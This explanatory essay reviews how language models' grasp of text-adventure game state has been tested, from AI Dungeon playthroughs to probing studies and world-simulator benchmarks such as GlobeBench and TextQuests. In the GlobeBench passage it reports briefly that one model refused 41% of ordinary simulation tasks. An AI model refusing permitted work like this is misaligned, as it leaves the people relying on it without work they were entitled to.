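Even the useful failures are weak evidence. Shane was one player, and she chose excerpts to entertain her readers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of replying sensibly to each command, independent of its other replies. Its chance of getting through forty commands without a bad reply is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Shane would therefore find something funny to publish in nearly every session of that length, and readers could not tell this model from a much worse one from the excerpts.

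Random sampling of tokens also makes a single reply hard to interpret. If GPT-2 had given the sign's actual words a 40% chance and divided the rest among many vague remarks, Shane would usually have got a vague remark, even though the correct answer was the most likely single reply. She could have returned to the same point and repeated the command twenty times. Twenty failures would have made a success rate above about 14% unlikely.

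The successes are ambiguous too. When Shane's dragon won a baking contest and decided to return to her crag, the model may have represented the player as a dragon with a home, or it may have used "crag" because the word often appears near "dragon".

Both of Shane's 2019 games used models that were small by later standards, so their failures can't establish a limit on language models in general. The sessions do show that certain failures can happen, since one clear example is enough to show that. Shane also tried things that few test designers would think of, such as joining a band of orcs.

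The two researchers who played AI Dungeon as a unicorn valued this kind of exploration more highly. In a 2020 article, they argued that play is a useful way to evaluate language models because the usual methods work poorly for open-ended writing. GLUE, then a standard benchmark, used nine sets of language tasks with right and wrong answers. Automatic scores for generated text measured its overlap with reference texts, which don't exist for a story improvised during a game. Reading the code would not be enough either, since a model's behaviour comes largely from training.

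They thought the game's editing commands were especially useful, because players could change one line and see how the story continued. In their own story, the game made an American inventor a man. They changed the pronoun in one sentence to a female one, and the model later referred to the inventor as "she". This comes closer to an experiment than anything in Shane's posts, because they changed one part of the input and observed the result. But this was one example, and a model could copy a pronoun without representing a person.

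The researchers proposed play as a supplement to scholarly testing, which seems right. Players can discover failures nobody thought to look for, but they can't easily measure how common those failures are. More players would not solve this. AI Dungeon's Reddit community had 31,000 members when the article was written, but wacky playthroughs dominated its top posts.

### Looking for game facts inside a model

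A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, which it uses in later steps of its calculation. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether these numbers contain facts about a game. They studied BART and T5, language models from about the same period as GPT-2.

One of their tests used TextWorld, a program that generates simple text adventures and records the state of each game. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 4,000 game transcripts and then froze their parameters. They knew from TextWorld's records whether statements such as "the chest is open" were true, false or still undetermined at each point in a game.

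They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's numbers for words such as "chest" and predicts whether a statement is true. The probe did little more than weight and combine these numbers, so that it could read out a fact the model had already worked out but could not easily work out the fact itself. For example, if the player takes a key that was the only thing in a chest, the chest becomes empty even though no sentence mentions this.

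With T5, the probe got every fact right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects tested, and it got the complete game state right 53.8% of the time. Guessing that nothing had changed since the start scored 74.1% and 9.7%, and a probe on a model with random parameters did about as well as that guess. These baselines make the high score for individual objects less impressive, but the gap in complete states is hard to explain if the model contained no information about the situation.

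The researchers also tested whether the model used this information when it wrote. They gave it two stories about beakers of coloured liquid. The stories began identically, but the first beaker was emptied in one and the second beaker in the other. The researchers then took the numbers for the second beaker from the story in which it was empty and put them into the other story's numbers. The combined numbers corresponded to a situation that neither story described, in which both beakers were empty.

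T5 then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original stories. Changing the model's internal numbers had changed its writing as expected.

These results contradict the representation claim if it covers all language models, but they don't show what GPT-2 represented in Shane's games. Li and colleagues tested T5 and BART, which process the whole input together, while GPT-2 processes each token using only the text before it. The situations they tested also contained only a few objects. They left open whether a model's bad sentences come from errors in its representation, so GPT-2 might have represented the sign's words correctly and still written something else.

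### Scoring predicted changes

Another approach is to give a model a complete game state and an action, then compare its prediction of the next state with the real one. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 this way on 31 small text games. Each state was a structured list of objects and properties, so a program could check every value. The paper cites AI Dungeon as an earlier attempt to represent a world purely through a language model's output, "with inconsistent results".

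Suppose a cup is in a sink and the player turns on the tap. The action directly changes the sink from off to on. The water then fills the cup, a change the player did not ask for. Wang and colleagues scored these two kinds of change separately, using a sample of 2,954 transitions.

When something did change, GPT-4 correctly predicted the direct effects of actions at most 77.1% of the time, and the changes that followed in the environment at most 49.7% of the time. When it had to predict both together, its best score was 59.9%. It had particular trouble with properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

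GPT-4 received the correct previous state every time, so forgetting cannot explain these errors. But the errors don't imply that it represented nothing, since it often predicted the changes correctly.

Wang and colleagues also warned that errors would build up over a longer game. At 59.9% per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row would be 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it in ten-step games, and the calculation assumes that every step is equally difficult and that one error doesn't affect the chance of another.

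### Results from 2025 and 2026

A later paper by a separate team, *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested models on longer games. It compared large general-purpose models with smaller ones that the team fine-tuned on game transcripts. The models had to predict the environment's exact response to an action. The environments included TextWorld and ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text.

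| Model | ALFWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 70.6% |

The TextWorld scores probably understate how well the models did, because a correct prediction counted as wrong if it was worded differently. Even so, the fine-tuned model clearly did best, though it had only 7 billion parameters. Its training was much like Whitmore's 2019 method, but with a newer model and 40,000 transcripts for each environment.

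The team also had AI agents complete tasks inside the simulated games, then repeated the same actions in the real ones. In TextWorld, the repeated actions succeeded 92% as often as agents that played the real game from the start. Small errors had not ruined most of the longer games. For WebShop, a simulated shopping site with much more varied content, the figure was 67%.

These agents were trying to complete assigned tasks, so they had little reason to try unusual actions such as asking a giraffe for directions. Li and colleagues found that a simulator's usefulness depended on how much of the possible behaviour its training covered. A model that predicts ordinary TextWorld commands well might still do badly with a player like Shane.

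A 2026 survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, calls the advantage of fine-tuned models over prompted ones "one of the most consistent empirical findings in this field". But in a newer benchmark, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), two specialised text simulators ranked 15th and 19th of 20 models, behind most of the 18 general-purpose ones. The benchmark had 1,632 tasks, including 334 from games. The researchers work at Patronus AI, which made the 19th-place model. They did not test the 15th-place model before its specialised training, so the ranking doesn't show whether that training helped. Fine-tuning may work best in environments close to the training data.

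Each task gave the model the full history of an interaction and one final action, and a real program supplied the correct result. One wrong value made a whole answer wrong, and refusals counted as failures. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13%. Claude Opus 5.5 came third despite refusing 41% of the tasks.

The models did worst when an action affected things not named in it. Their average score was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only named things, and 5.1% when it also changed unnamed ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 34.3% in this last group. Most of those tasks were also long and required a lot of output, so the side effects may not have been the only difficulty.

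In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player's next attempt to craft an item would succeed, even though the player had already used up the crafting quota. The limit had been stated eleven turns earlier. The mistake resembles AI Dungeon's tendency to accept players' commands, although Qwen had the text it needed to reject this one.

A harder task depended on a number that the history never displayed. The opening action gave the rules for calculating it, and 49 later events set or changed it over 720 turns. GPT-6 Astra got the correct value, 89, and correctly answered the first request that depended on it. Astra could not have copied the value from its input, so it must have worked it out from the history. It still failed 20 of the 76 tasks of this kind. Grok 4.6 got 262, then applied the rules correctly to that wrong number.

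Saban and colleagues tested only one prediction at a time, each made from a correct history. Their scores therefore don't measure how well GPT-6 Astra would run a whole adventure, in which its own mistakes would become part of the history.

### Playing a game and simulating one

Other tests have language models play text adventures, which is a different task. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used 25 games from Infocom, the company that published Zork. The original programs kept the game state, and the models only chose commands. Each model could take up to 500 steps and received the full history of its game, which sometimes exceeded 100,000 tokens.

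GPT-5 did best among the models in the main comparison, completing an average of 37.8% of the checkpoints without hints and 70.0% with Infocom's official hint booklets. These scores are from 2025 and don't cover later models. The errors are still informative because the models had the relevant text. In Zork I, they misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. In Wishbringer, most models struggled to climb back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used going up.

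A model's mistake about the game world does less damage when the model is only the player. If it tries to light a lamp it isn't carrying, Zork rejects the command and the lamp stays where it was. If the model is simulating the game, it may describe the lamp lighting up and then have to continue from that description. Shane played while GPT-2 simulated the game, so results from models playing Infocom games are only indirect evidence about her sessions.

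A more recent LessWrong post, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, reports that Claude Opus 5, running inside additional software written by the game's author, was the first model to finish a custom ten-room text adventure. The player had to collect three keys and find a handle for a crank that turned one of the rooms. If Claude had been simulating this dungeon instead of playing in it, it would have had to keep the keys, the handle and the direction of the room consistent in its own replies, whatever the player typed.
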